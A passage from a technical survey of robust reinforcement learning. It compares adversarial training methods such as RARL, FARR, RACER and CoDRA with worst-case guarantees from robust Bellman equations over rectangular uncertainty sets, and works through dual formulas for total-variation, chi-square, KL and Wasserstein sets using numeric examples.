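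There is good reason to doubt that learned adversaries come close to the policy's minimum return. Stanton and colleagues compared an adversary that chose the harmful shift by following the critic's gradient with one that learned a simple linear rule. Policies trained against the linear rule were more robust, although the gradient should point in the most damaging direction. Stanton and colleagues conjecture that the critic's estimates are so biased that its gradient often leads to states where the estimate is unreliable instead of states where the policy does badly. An adversary left over from training has the further problem that it learned mostly against earlier versions of the policy. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the policy and training a new adversary, but the return under that adversary is still only an upper bound on the minimum.

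When the policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. If there are few enough states to list, this problem can be solved exactly, and the return under the resulting adversary equals the policy's worst-case return. With neural networks and continuous states, the search is not guaranteed to find that minimum. Methods based on explicit sets of transition kernels avoid the search by using duality, which can give a lower bound on the worst-case return.

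### Alternating training can destabilise the system

So far the argument has assumed that training ends with a sensible pair of policies. Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), checked this in the linear-quadratic setting, the simplest standard model in control theory. The next state is a linear function of the current state x, the control u and the disturbance w:

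x_next = A x + B u + C w

The players compete over a cost, so the controller wants it low and the adversary wants it high. Each step costs

Q x² + R_u u² − R_w w²

when all the quantities are single numbers. The last term charges the adversary for the size of its push. It is enough to consider linear policies, u = −K x and w = −L x, so each player has to learn only one number. The state is then multiplied at every step by A − BK − CL. If that multiplier lies between −1 and 1, disturbances die out. Otherwise the state generally grows without limit, and the cost no longer has a meaning to learn from.

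In the paper's example, the multiplier is 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. The starting point, K = −4.6, looks like a reasonable controller because it gives a multiplier of 0.63 when the adversary does nothing (L = 0). The adversary then improves while K stays fixed. The paper's constants (Q = R_u = 1 and R_w = 2.0736) give the following total costs for a starting state of 1.

| Adversary's L | Multiplier | Total cost |
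|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 37 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 51 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 103 |
| 2.4 | 0.99 | 513 |

The penalty for pushing grows much more slowly than the damage, so the adversary always gains by pushing harder. At L = 2.47, the multiplier reaches 1 and the system becomes unstable. Smaller steps do not help. Zhang and colleagues used a step size of one ten-billionth, and the adversary still moved straight toward the unstable region.

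The usual scheme fails even from a better starting point. At K = −6.6 the adversary has a best response, L = −2.56, and the system is stable, with a multiplier of −0.65. The scheme fails at the next step, which optimises the controller against this fixed adversary. At K = −6.6 the controller slightly overcorrects, and the adversary pushes in the direction of the overcorrection, so the controller can correct less and let the adversary's push do the rest. The controller even benefits from large states, because the fixed adversary pushes in proportion to the state and the cost formula subtracts the adversary's effort. The total cost falls from 54 at K = −6.6 to −54 at K = −3, and the system becomes unstable if the correction is weakened past K = −2.92. A controller with K = −3 would also be useless on its own, because without the adversary's push the state grows by 35 per cent at every step.

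Zhang and colleagues obtained both failures with exact gradients. Reinforcement learning normally estimates gradients from sampled runs, which adds noise and can only make the failures worse.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, the adversary starts from a harmless policy, such as L = 0, and trains until it reaches its best response to the current controller. The controller is then updated by a single step, and the inner loop restarts so that the controller can't keep improving against a fixed adversary. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the optimal robust controller, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of controller steps, and that every intermediate controller withstands its own worst adversary.

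The proof requires the controller's steps to be smaller than a bound that depends on the system's constants. It also requires the first controller to be "robustly stabilizing", which roughly means that it keeps the system stable even against the adversary's best response. Equivalently, the controlled system's H∞ norm must be below 1. This norm is the largest factor by which the system can amplify a disturbance, with the sizes of the disturbance and the response weighted by the constants in the cost. It is about 1.33 for K = −4.6 and 0.95 for K = −6.6. If the first controller fails this test, Zhang and colleagues adjust it in small steps that reduce the norm until it passes. With this adjustment, the example that started at K = −4.6 converged, even when the controller and adversary simply took turns making one update each.

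This remedy guarantees an upper bound on how strongly disturbances affect the states and controls. The bound also holds for nonlinear disturbances, so it covers some of the error from approximating a nonlinear machine with a linear model. However, Zhang and colleagues prove it only for linear systems and leave nonlinear systems to future work, and the starting test requires computing or estimating the H∞ norm. Nobody can run that test on a neural network that is learning to make Walker walk, and the RARL policies that barely walked in Tanabe and colleagues' comparison show that training can fail there too.

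### An adversary that makes the task impossible

The policy and the adversary can converge to a bad solution. An adversary with few limits on how it changes the environment can create conditions in which no policy does well, and it will choose those conditions if it minimises the return.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the protagonist drives a car that must merge onto a highway, and the adversary controls how aggressively another car drives. After about 20 rounds of training, the adversary had learned to block the lane before the protagonist could enter it, so every policy ended with a crash at the end of the ramp. The protagonist had no direction in which to improve because all actions led to the same bad return, and its reward stayed at its minimum for the rest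 of training.

The protagonist can also settle on a wrong policy. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example called Lava World, a grid where the protagonist searches a small platform for a hidden goal. The protagonist loses 1 point per step for up to 20 steps. If it steps into the surrounding lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends. The adversary chooses the goal's location and may put it in the lava. Searching the platform then loses 20 points and jumping into the lava loses about 15, so the protagonist learns to jump at once. This is the correct solution to the max-min problem as posed, but the problem is badly posed because the uncertainty set includes unreachable goals. Domain randomization produced the same behaviour, because most of the possible locations were in the lava.

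Lanier and colleagues point out that setting the adversary's limits by trial becomes impractical when it controls many coefficients, layouts and events at once.

In physical control, too, the adversary can easily become too strong for the policy. Zhai, Luo and colleagues, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022), observe that for machines that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller. A robot that cannot yet stand is easy to knock over, so the training data consist mostly of falls, which can leave the policy less robust than before.

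### Repairs that restrain the adversary

Most repairs selectively weaken the adversary. This tends to improve training, but an adversary that is no longer trained to minimise the return gives a looser upper bound on the worst-case return.

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds. Huang and colleagues argue that this fits robust learning better than simultaneous play, because engineers fix a policy before it faces real conditions. In their method, the protagonist's policy update includes a term for how the adversary's best response will change with the policy. Ordinary alternating training omits this term, which is why the controller in the linear-quadratic example exploited an adversary that was held fixed.

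Huang and colleagues also change what the adversary wants. It maximises

α × (−protagonist's return) + (1 − α) × (best return any policy could get)

where a separately trained agent supplies an estimate of the second quantity. An impossible environment has a low best return, so creating one no longer pays. With α = 1 the adversary is the ordinary one, and with α = 0.5 it maximises regret, the difference between the best possible return and the actual one. On the highway, with α = 0.5, the protagonist learned to merge and then move straight into the far lane. It earned more than its rivals across the tested levels of aggression. In a lunar-landing task with delayed actions, values of 0.4 and 0.5 worked well, 0.6 and 1 made the policy too cautious, and 0 left it fragile. The new update rule also reduced the variation between training runs. The supporting theory establishes convergence only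 to a local solution, under smoothness conditions, and puts no floor under the return. What the method adds is steadier training, at the price of handling a matrix with n² entries for a policy with n parameters.

FARR, the method of Lanier and colleagues, removes infeasible environments from the set by penalizing the adversary heavily for picking them. An environment counts as feasible if some policy can achieve a return of at least λ in it, a threshold the designer chooses. Feasibility isn't known in advance, so the algorithm trains a separate policy in each proposed environment and checks whether it reaches λ.

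In Lava World, with λ = −10, the protagonist learned to search the platform. On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, the adversary chose the distribution of horizontal pushes, and some distributions made progress virtually impossible. Ordinary max-min training failed on all three robots. FARR reached a high worst-case return over the feasible environments at every λ tested, whereas domain randomization and regret matched it only in some cases. λ is a return that some specialised policy can reach in each feasible environment. It is not a guarantee for the robust policy, which has to cope with all of them and may earn less. The adversary also finds its environments by random search, three new ones per round, so the worst return it finds is still only an upper bound on the true worst case. FARR improves the choice of environments to train against, but it does not prove a lower bound on the policy's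 return.

RACER, a method by Wu and colleagues, uses a risk-sensitive adversary that attacks less strongly when the robot is already in danger. It computes a risk score from physical quantities, such as how far the torso has dropped below a safe height, and subtracts the score from the adversary's reward. A second component penalises disagreement between the underlying algorithm's two critics. The algorithm always uses the lower of their two estimates, so large disagreements make its value estimates systematically too low.

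Against newly trained adversaries, RACER's policies averaged 300 on Walker-Run, compared with 258 for RARL. On Cartpole the two methods were nearly equal, at 498.5 and 497.8. On Hopper RACER led by 190 to 153, but this is weak evidence because the standard deviation was 191 over five training runs. All the support for RACER is experimental, so it offers better training but no guarantee of robustness. Its design also leaves open whether its policies can handle disturbances that don't ease off when a robot is about to fall, such as a real gust of wind.

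A fixed limit on the adversary's strength can make attacks too weak in open terrain but still allow fatal ones on a narrow bridge. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the limit separately for each situation. Under any allowed attack, the agent must still be able to achieve the worst-case return plus at least a fraction α of the gap between the worst-case and normal returns. If the best return from some state is 100 normally and 20 under the worst attack, then with α = 0.6 the attack must leave a return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 achievable.

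In a small grid world with altered dynamics, standard robust planning became so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while the modified version with α = 0.3 reached the goal. But if the uncertainty set is large enough for the worst attack to remove all reward everywhere, the rewards preserved by the modified version keep their original ranking, so the agent has no reason to choose a safe detour instead of the bridge. The neural-network experiments cover only false observations on HalfCheetah, where α = 0.6 gave the best results. Schott and colleagues leave attacks on the dynamics to future work. The promised fraction is again what a policy adapted to the attack could earn, not a guaranteed minimum for the trained policy.

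CoDRA, the method that Lee and Lee tested on the two-link pendulum, replaces the adversary's objective with the accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared force. The adversary gains from pushing harder only if the cost rises proportionally faster than the squared force. In a linear system with quadratic costs that starts at rest, doubling every push quadruples both, so the ratio stays the same and the adversary can raise it only by changing the timing or direction of its pushes.

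On the two-link pendulum with normal masses and a constant sideways force of 4, CoDRA's controller let the pendulum fall in 8 per cent of episodes, compared with 54 to 100 per cent for the rival methods. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit, the pendulum fell in 78 per cent of episodes with CoDRA and 87 to 100 per cent with the others. CoDRA lost this advantage on the easier single pendulum, where RARL had a lower cost both without a disturbance (0.59 against 1.91) and under the largest force (28.5 against 34.1), and domain randomization performed better under the worst change of masses.

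The ratio resembles the squared H∞ norm, but Lee and Lee say explicitly that it is not a formal guarantee of that type. The squared norm is the largest ratio over all disturbances, while CoDRA measures the ratio for one trained adversary. This is the upper-bound problem again, except that the measured ratio is a lower bound on the largest one.

**Dissipation constraints.** The repair that comes closest to a quantified guarantee borrows an idea from physics, where a system cannot release more energy than it has stored and received. Let V(s) ≥ 0 be a learned measure of the "energy" stored in state s, c the cost of a step and w the disturbance. The constraint is

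V(s') − V(s) ≤ η² ‖w‖² − c

Adding up this inequality over a whole run cancels all the intermediate values of V and leaves

total cost ≤ η² × (total squared disturbance) + V(starting state)

If η = 2, the initial stored energy is 10 and the squares of the disturbances sum to 5, the total cost cannot exceed 30. This bound holds for all such disturbances, so we don't need to search for the worst one.

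The bound holds only if the constraint is true at every step the system might take. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) turns such a constraint into a penalty averaged over recorded steps. The average violation can be small even if the violation is large in a state that training never visited. Zhai and colleagues impose constraints derived from the same principle on both the controller and the adversary to keep the system stable during training. They report better robustness to environmental changes in simulation, and a policy that flew a real quadcopter without further training and outperformed a conventional controller. For a neural network, these results are evidence of steadier training, but the bound still depends on a constraint that nobody has checked at every possible step.

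A verifier can do that checking. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) combines adversarial training with the verifier α,β-CROWN, a program that proves statements about neural networks for every input in a bounded region. For a stated class of model errors, the state must never leave the region, and the dissipation inequality must hold throughout it. The adversary helps find a controller that can meet these conditions, and the verifier provides the certificate if the proof succeeds. The certificate bounds the size of the errors relative to the size of the disturbance, not the lowest expected return over a set of kernels.

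## How does a worst-case guarantee over a set of transition kernels work?

Robust dynamic programming splits the minimisation over whole transition kernels into a small minimisation for each state and action, and computes the solution to each. This gives a lower bound on a policy's worst-case return, whereas a search for harmful environments gives only an upper bound.

### Sets that split by state and action

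In a robust Markov decision process whose uncertainty set U can have any shape, even the worst-case return of one fixed policy is hard to compute. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, attributes the difficulty to the return, which contains products of transition probabilities from different states and so need not be a convex function of the kernel. Suppose a robot has to cross two icy patches, and it gets over the first with probability p and the second with probability q. It reaches the far side with probability pq. If U ties q to p in some complicated way, the worst value of p depends on how q changes with it.

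The problem becomes easy if the two probabilities can vary separately. If p and q can each be anywhere between 0.8 and 0.9, the worst case is 0.8 on both patches, and the robot gets across with probability 0.64. Rectangularity is the assumption that the whole set allows this kind of separate variation. In its usual form, (s, a)-rectangularity, each state s and action a has its own set U(s, a) of next-state distributions, and U contains every kernel formed by taking one distribution from each of these sets. The name comes from the permitted pairs (p, q), which fill a rectangle.

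Designers usually let U(s, a) contain all distributions within some radius of the nominal one. As Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) note in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, the radius can depend on the state and action, so an engineer can allow more error for movements that the simulator models badly.

A weaker form, s-rectangularity, keeps the states separate but allows the transition probabilities for different actions in the same state to be linked. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a shop that orders stock each day. Demand may depend on how much stock the shop holds, but not on the size of today's order, because customers don't know it. An s-rectangular set can satisfy this restriction. An (s, a)-rectangular set also contains the kernels in which demand is low whenever the order is large and high whenever the order is small.

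When the transition probabilities of different actions are linked, the best policy may have to choose at random. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. A policy that always chooses the same action never reaches the good state in the worst case. A policy that chooses between them with a coin toss reaches it half the time, whatever p is.

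Rectangularity also leaves out the dependence among all the states that an unknown but constant friction value creates. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cautions that a single unknown kernel chosen at the outset need not define the same problem as a set of distributions for each state and action.

### The robust Bellman equation

For a single known kernel, the Bellman equation cuts the return after the first step. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. With an (s, a)-rectangular set, the average becomes the lowest average that any permitted distribution gives:

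V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s') V(s') ]

The sum is over the possible next states s'. The step from whole kernels to this equation relies on rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice of distribution for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere. The adversary can therefore minimise the next step and the rest of the future independently. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the inner minimum as a local optimisation problem that goes directly into the Bellman equation. One can evaluate a given policy, instead of finding the best one, by replacing the maximum over actions with the policy's choice.

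For example, a robot can either walk or sprint. While upright, it earns 2.8 per step by walking or 3.4 by sprinting. A fall ends the run, so the fallen state is worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9. In the simulator, the robot stays upright with probability 0.9 per step when walking and 0.88 when sprinting. The designer trusts the simulator less for sprinting, so sets a total variation radius of 0.1 for walking and 0.2 for sprinting. The probability of staying upright could therefore be as low as 0.8 for walking and 0.68 for sprinting.

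In the simulator, a robot that always walks has an expected return of 2.8 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 14.7, and one that always sprints has 16.3. Ordinary reinforcement learning would choose sprinting. If V is the value of being upright, the robust equation reads

V = max( 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 V, 3.4 + 0.9 × 0.68 V )

and its solution is V = 10. At that value, walking gives 2.8 + 7.2 = 10 and sprinting gives 3.4 + 6.12 = 9.52, so the robust policy walks. It gives up 1.6 points in the simulator to raise its worst case from 8.8, the figure for constant sprinting, to 10. The sacrifice can pay off far more than this. Panaganti and Kalathil prove that a policy optimised for the nominal kernel alone can do as badly in the worst case as one that acts at random.

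### Why repeated updates converge

One can solve the equation in this example by hand. With thousands of states, one can use robust value iteration, which starts with a guess for V, usually 0 everywhere, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats until the values stop changing.

The method works because each update brings any two guesses closer together. Grand-Clément proves this for a fixed kernel from two properties of the update. Raising V in some state never lowers the result, because probabilities are not negative. Adding a constant c to V in every state adds exactly γc to the result, because probabilities sum to 1. Both properties still hold after taking the minimum over distributions and the maximum over actions, because each distribution's average has them, and if every number in a collection rises by γc, so do the smallest and the largest.

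Suppose two guesses, V and W, differ by at most d in any state. Then V is at most W + d everywhere, so the update of V is at most the update of W plus γd. The same holds with V and W exchanged, so the updated guesses differ by at most γd. This makes the update a contraction. There can be only one solution, because the update would leave two different solutions unchanged and so could not shrink the distance between them.

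If one of the two guesses is the solution, the argument implies that each round multiplies the error by at most γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the initial error is at most 100, and 459 rounds bring it below 1. The table shows the rounds for the two gaits.

| Round | Walking | Sprinting | New value of being upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.800 | 3.400 | 3.400 |
| 2 | 5.248 | 5.481 | 5.481 |
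| 3 | 6.746 | 6.754 | 6.754 |
| 4 | 7.663 | 7.534 | 7.663 |
| 5 | 8.317 | 8.090 | 8.317 |
| 10 | 9.674 | 9.243 | 9.674 |
| Limit | 10.000 | 9.520 | 10.000 |

Sprinting is better in the first three rounds because they include rewards from only a few steps ahead, so a fall loses little future reward. From the fourth round on, walking is better.

If rewards are never negative and the first guess is 0, the values only rise from round to round, and the value computed in any round is a lower bound on the worst-case return of the actions chosen in that round. The bound therefore holds even if the computation stops early. Stopping after round 3 would select the wrong gait, constant sprinting, but the computed value of 6.754 would still be a correct lower bound on that gait's actual worst-case return of 8.8.

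### What the guarantee covers

Let V be the solution of the robust Bellman equation and π the policy that picks the maximising action in each state. The guarantee is

expected return of π from s under P ≥ V(s), for every state s and every kernel P in U

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) states it in the same form, as a return that the robust policy achieves under any admissible kernel. The guarantee holds because, under any such kernel, the next-state distribution lies in U(s, a), so the average of V at the next state cannot be lower than the minimum in the equation. Hence V(s) is at most the immediate reward plus γ times that average. Applying the same inequality at each later state shows that, after n steps, V(s) is at most the expected reward collected so far plus a remainder multiplied by γⁿ, which goes to zero.

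The guarantee depends on these conditions:

- For every state and action, the real next-state distribution lies in U(s, a).
- The agent observes the true state, the rewards are known and bounded, and γ is below 1.
- The designer knows the nominal kernel at the centre of the set. If it is only an estimate from samples, the bound needs a further allowance for the estimation error.
- V solves the equation or lies below the solution, as it does when the iteration starts from 0 and stops early.

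The proof does not require the real kernel to be the same at every step. The floor may change as the robot walks, even in response to what the robot has done, as long as each next-state distribution stays within its set. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, the worst case is just as bad when the kernel has to stay fixed, because the adversary can find the most damaging distribution for each state and action once and use it every time. Wang and colleagues prove that the equation gives the exact worst-case value whether the policy and the adversary each use the full history, use only the current state and time, or follow one fixed rule.

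For s-rectangular sets, the same result holds if the sets are convex and the policy may choose its actions randomly. Without these conditions, a policy with memory can sometimes get more reward against a fixed kernel than the equation predicts, because it learns from experience which kernel is in use.

The bound is exact when the uncertainty set is rectangular. If the real set is not rectangular but fits inside a rectangular one, the guarantee for the larger set still holds for it, though the guaranteed return may be lower than necessary.

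The robot is guaranteed an expected return of at least 10 from walking on any floor where the chance of a fall is at most 0.2 per step. The guarantee doesn't cover a floor where the chance is 0.25, and the actual return there is 8.6.

### One worst case, four ways to measure distance

The inner minimum still has to be computed. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, each round of value iteration requires 10,000 minimisations, each over 1,000 unknown probabilities. Duality, a standard optimisation tool, reduces each minimisation to a search over a single number, called the dual variable. The details depend on how the designer measures distance, and *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers the four common choices.

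In the walking robot example, the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so the nominal average is 9. In the worst case, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the average is 8. The table gives the distance between these two distributions under each measure, where p is the changed distribution and p₀ is the nominal one. Panaganti and Kalathil use the same definitions for the first three measures.

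| Measure | Definition | Distance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|p − p₀\| | ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1 |
| Chi-square | Σ (p − p₀)² / p₀ | 0.01/0.9 + 0.01/0.1 = 0.111 |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | Σ p ln(p / p₀) | 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.0444 |
| Wasserstein | Least probability × distance moved | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The Wasserstein figure assumes that the two states are a distance of 1 apart. Because there are only two possible next states, the probability of staying upright determines the whole distribution. All four distances grow as this probability falls below 0.9. For each distance, the lowest probability in a set whose radius equals the figure in the table is therefore 0.8, and the set's worst case is 8.

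The four sets agree here only because the radii were chosen to make them agree. The next table keeps the first three radii and changes the nominal probability of staying upright.

| Nominal probability | Nominal average | Total variation 0.1 | Chi-square 0.111 | KL 0.0444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 8.90 | 9.57 | 9.48 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
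| 0.5 | 5 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 3.52 |

Total variation subtracts one point in every row. Chi-square and KL subtract most where the nominal outcome is uncertain and nothing where it is certain, because both distances become infinite if a kernel gives any probability to an event that the nominal kernel rules out. A chi-square or KL set around a deterministic simulator therefore contains only that simulator. Chen and colleagues make the related observation, in their monograph on the statistics of reinforcement learning, that total variation sets have much the same shape everywhere, while chi-square sets depend strongly on the distribution at their centre.

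### Total variation and chi-square

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, give the dual formulas for these two sets, which they derive from Iyengar's results. Write E₀ for the average under the nominal distribution, σ for the radius and V_min for the lowest value of any state. For total variation, the worst-case average is

max over α of { E₀[min(V, α)] − σ (α − V_min) }

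The dual variable α caps the values and lies between the lowest and the highest. In the example, the expression is 0.9α − 0.1α = 0.8α, which reaches its maximum of 8 at α = 10.

The cap is easier to understand with a third state. Suppose the next state is worth 20 with probability 0.06, 10 with probability 0.84 and 0 with probability 0.1, an average of 9.6. A total variation radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move 0.1 of the probability. It does the most damage by moving probability from the most valuable states to the worst one, so it takes all 0.06 from the state worth 20 and 0.04 from the state worth 10. The new average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The formula gives the same answer at α = 10, where the capped average is 9 and the deduction is 1. The best α is the value of the state the adversary is taking from when its allowance runs out.

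Any other α gives a number that is too low. Capping the values cannot raise their average, and a total variation change of σ can lower the average of the capped values by at most σ times their range, α − V_min. In the three-state case, α = 20 gives 7.6 and α = 5 gives 4, both lower bounds on 8.

For chi-square, the worst-case average is

max over α of { E₀[min(V, α)] − √( σ × Var₀[min(V, α)] ) }

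where Var₀ is the variance under the nominal distribution. The two outcomes have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 9. With σ = 0.111, the deduction is √(0.111 × 9) = 1, which leaves 8. The formula rests on the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which implies that a distribution within chi-square distance σ can lower an average by at most √σ standard deviations. This holds for the capped values at every α, so again each α gives a valid lower bound.

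The deduction is now proportional to the spread of the outcomes, and the cap now prevents negative probabilities. The distribution that would lower the average by the full √σ standard deviations takes probability from each state in proportion to how far its value is above the average. For a large radius, this would make the probabilities of some very valuable states negative. When the best α is below the highest value, the worst distribution gives no probability to states worth more than α. In the two-outcome example, the cap stays at 10 for every radius below 9, the chi-square distance to a distribution in which the fall is certain.

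### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The KL distance between two distributions is the average, under the changed distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. For a radius ε, Kim and Sreenath derive the worst-case average as

max over η > 0 of { −(1/η) ln E₀[e^(−ηV)] − ε/η }

The dual variable η, which they describe as an inverse temperature, a term from physics, controls how strongly the adversary concentrates on bad outcomes. Each η defines a tilted distribution, obtained by multiplying the nominal probability of every state by e^(−ηV) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At η = 0, this is the nominal distribution. As η grows, probability shifts from the valuable states towards the worst one, and the KL distance from the nominal distribution increases. The best η makes this distance equal to the radius.

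In the example, the tilted probability of a fall has to be 0.2. This requires e^(−10η) = 0.444, so η = 0.081. The average of e^(−ηV) is then 0.9 × 0.444 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the formula gives

(0.693 − 0.044) / 0.081 = 8.0

The KL radius limits the adversary's changes, and 1/η is the rate at which the worst-case value falls as that radius grows. Here 1/η is about 12.3, so increasing the radius by 0.01 lowers the worst-case value by about 0.12.

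A simpler method would assume that the worst possible next state always occurs. Kim and Sreenath point out that this assumption falls outside the set unless the radius is very large. In the example, a distribution in which the fall is certain has a KL distance of ln(1/0.1) = 2.3 from the nominal distribution, about 52 times the radius.

### Wasserstein distance

The first three measures compare the probabilities of each state separately and ignore how similar the states are. Moving probability from standing upright to a slight lean counts the same as moving it to lying on the floor, if leaning and lying have the same nominal probability. The Wasserstein distance is the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance d(s, s') between the two states.

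Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the designer chooses the distance between states and the radius. Both choices affect the worst case. If the upright and fallen states are 2 apart instead of 1, a radius of 0.1 allows only 0.05 of the probability to move, and the worst case is 8.5 instead of 8. The Wasserstein distance suits physical disturbances. For the light sliding block pushed with 5 newtons, it is 0.05 whether or not the simulator adds noise, while the total variation distance depends heavily on the noise.

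Zhu and colleagues credit Yang (2017) with using duality to turn this minimisation into a finite convex problem when the nominal distribution has finitely many outcomes. For a radius δ, the worst-case average is

max over λ ≥ 0 of { E₀[ min over s' of ( V(s') + λ d(s, s') ) ] − λδ }

where s now stands for the next state under the nominal distribution and s' for the state to which the adversary moves it. The dual variable λ is a price per unit of effort. For each nominal outcome, the adversary compares leaving it alone with moving it somewhere worse and paying for the distance.

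At λ = 10 in the example, moving from the upright to the fallen state lowers the value by 10 but adds a penalty of 10, so the adversary gains nothing by moving. The average stays at 9, the deduction is 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the formula gives 8. At λ = 5, the penalty is smaller than the reduction in value, so the adversary moves all the upright probability to the fallen state, and the result is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4. At λ = 20, the penalty is larger than the reduction, so the adversary moves nothing, and the result is 9 − 2 = 7. The formula takes more computation than the other three because every trial value of λ requires a search for the best destination from each nominal outcome.

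### A badly chosen dual variable still gives a valid bound

Each dual formula has the form of a maximum, and every number inside the maximum is a lower bound on the worst case. This property is called weak duality. For KL sets, it follows from an inequality that holds for every distribution p and every η above 0:

average of V under p + (1/η) × KL(p, p₀) ≥ −(1/η) ln E₀[e^(−ηV)]

Within the set, the KL distance is at most ε. Replacing it with ε can only increase the left-hand side, and moving ε/η to the right-hand side then gives the dual formula. The derivation does not maximise over η, so the bound holds for any η. The table shows the bounds for different values of η in the example.

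| η | Lower bound on the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.51 |
| 0.05 | 7.85 |
| 0.081 | 8.00 |
| 0.2 | 7.31 |
| 1 | 2.26 |

A poor choice of η gives a lower bound that understates how safe the policy is but is still a true guarantee, unlike the upper bound from a weak adversary.

The two kinds of bound can also be combined to give a range for the worst case. At η = 0.05, the robot stays upright with probability 0.845 under the tilted distribution, whose KL distance from the nominal distribution is 0.015, well within the radius. This distribution is therefore permitted, and its average is 8.45, so the worst case cannot be higher than that. Together with the dual bound, this places the worst case between 7.85 and 8.45 without the need to solve the minimisation. Both bounds approach 8 as η approaches 0.081.

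The bounds hold for the whole return as well as for a single step. Kim and Sreenath show that the update is still a contraction when η is not the best choice. If η stays fixed at 0.05 when evaluating the walking policy, the iteration settles at 9.45 instead of 10. This guarantee is lower than it could be, but walking still earns at least 9.45 under every kernel in the set.

All of this assumes that the average E₀ is exact. If a program estimates it from sampled next states, the KL formula is too high on average, as Kim and Sreenath note, and the result may no longer be a lower bound.

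## Do the two approaches protect against the same changes?

Adversarial training can in principle protect against the same changes as a method that starts from an explicit set of transition kernels, because the permitted adversaries implicitly define such a set. Whether it does depends largely on two modelling choices: whether the adversary sees the agent's action before acting, and whether the environment can change at every step or keeps the same hidden parameters for a whole run.

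### The set behind an adversary

RARL's adversary sees the state and chooses its force at the same time as the protagonist chooses its torques. Suppose in one posture the adversary can push the robot from the left or the right, and the robot can brace against either side. The robot stays upright with probability 0.9 if it braces against the side the push comes from, and 0.5 otherwise.

If the adversary pushes from the left with probability q, the robot stays upright with probability 0.5 + 0.4q when it braces left and 0.9 − 0.4q when it braces right. Every q between 0 and 1 gives one such pair, and together the pairs form the uncertainty set for this posture. The same construction works for any range of forces:

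U(s) = all averages of P(s' | s, a, f) over the forces f allowed in state s, with the same weights for every action a

The adversary can choose its weights separately in each state, so the whole set is s-rectangular. It is not (s, a)-rectangular, because the push cannot depend on how the robot braces. A robot that braces by coin toss stays upright with probability 0.7 whatever q is. If the adversary saw the robot brace first, its set would be (s, a)-rectangular. It would then always push from the other side, and the probability would drop to 0.5.

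Grand-Clément explains this correspondence through stochastic games, which Shapley introduced in 1953 and Satia and Lave connected with robust decision problems in 1973. The adversary may pick its kernel at random, but the return depends only on the average kernel, so a mixture of pushes is equivalent to a single kernel in the set. With finitely many states and actions, an exact solution of the game therefore has a guarantee over all of U. As with other rectangular sets, the guarantee also covers forces that change during the run. Alternating training only approximates the solution, so a trained RARL policy does not have this guarantee.

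For a pendulum, one can calculate which changes of mass such a set contains. If there is no friction, multiplying the mass by k divides the acceleration produced by the controller's torque T by k. An extra torque of −(1 − 1/k)T has the same effect on the original pendulum. If T is at most 6 newton-metres, imitating a tripled mass requires at most 4 newton-metres of extra torque. By the same formula, an adversary limited to 4 newton-metres can imitate any mass from 0.6 to 3 times the original.

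To imitate the heavier pendulum, the adversary needs to know the controller's torque T, which it does not see. If the controller always applies the same torque in the same state, the adversary can infer T from the state, so a guarantee for that controller covers the heavier pendulum. The guarantee might not cover it if the controller randomises its torque.

An adversary is a poor way to model other changes. If the torque arrives one step late, the adversary may need up to 12 newton-metres to imitate the delay, which is the difference between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other. An adversary that strong could cancel everything the controller does, so no controller would succeed against it.

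### One hidden number, fixed for the whole run

The adversary with a limit of 4 newton-metres can also push in the most harmful direction at every step, which no constant mass would do. A guarantee against this adversary therefore protects against much more than a change of mass, and the extra protection can reduce performance under normal dynamics.

Suppose a delivery robot carries a load whose balance nobody has measured, and it has to turn left and then right. The left turn succeeds with probability t and the right turn with probability 1 − t, where t is between 0.3 and 0.7 and is the same for both turns. The robot attempts the right turn even if the left one fails.

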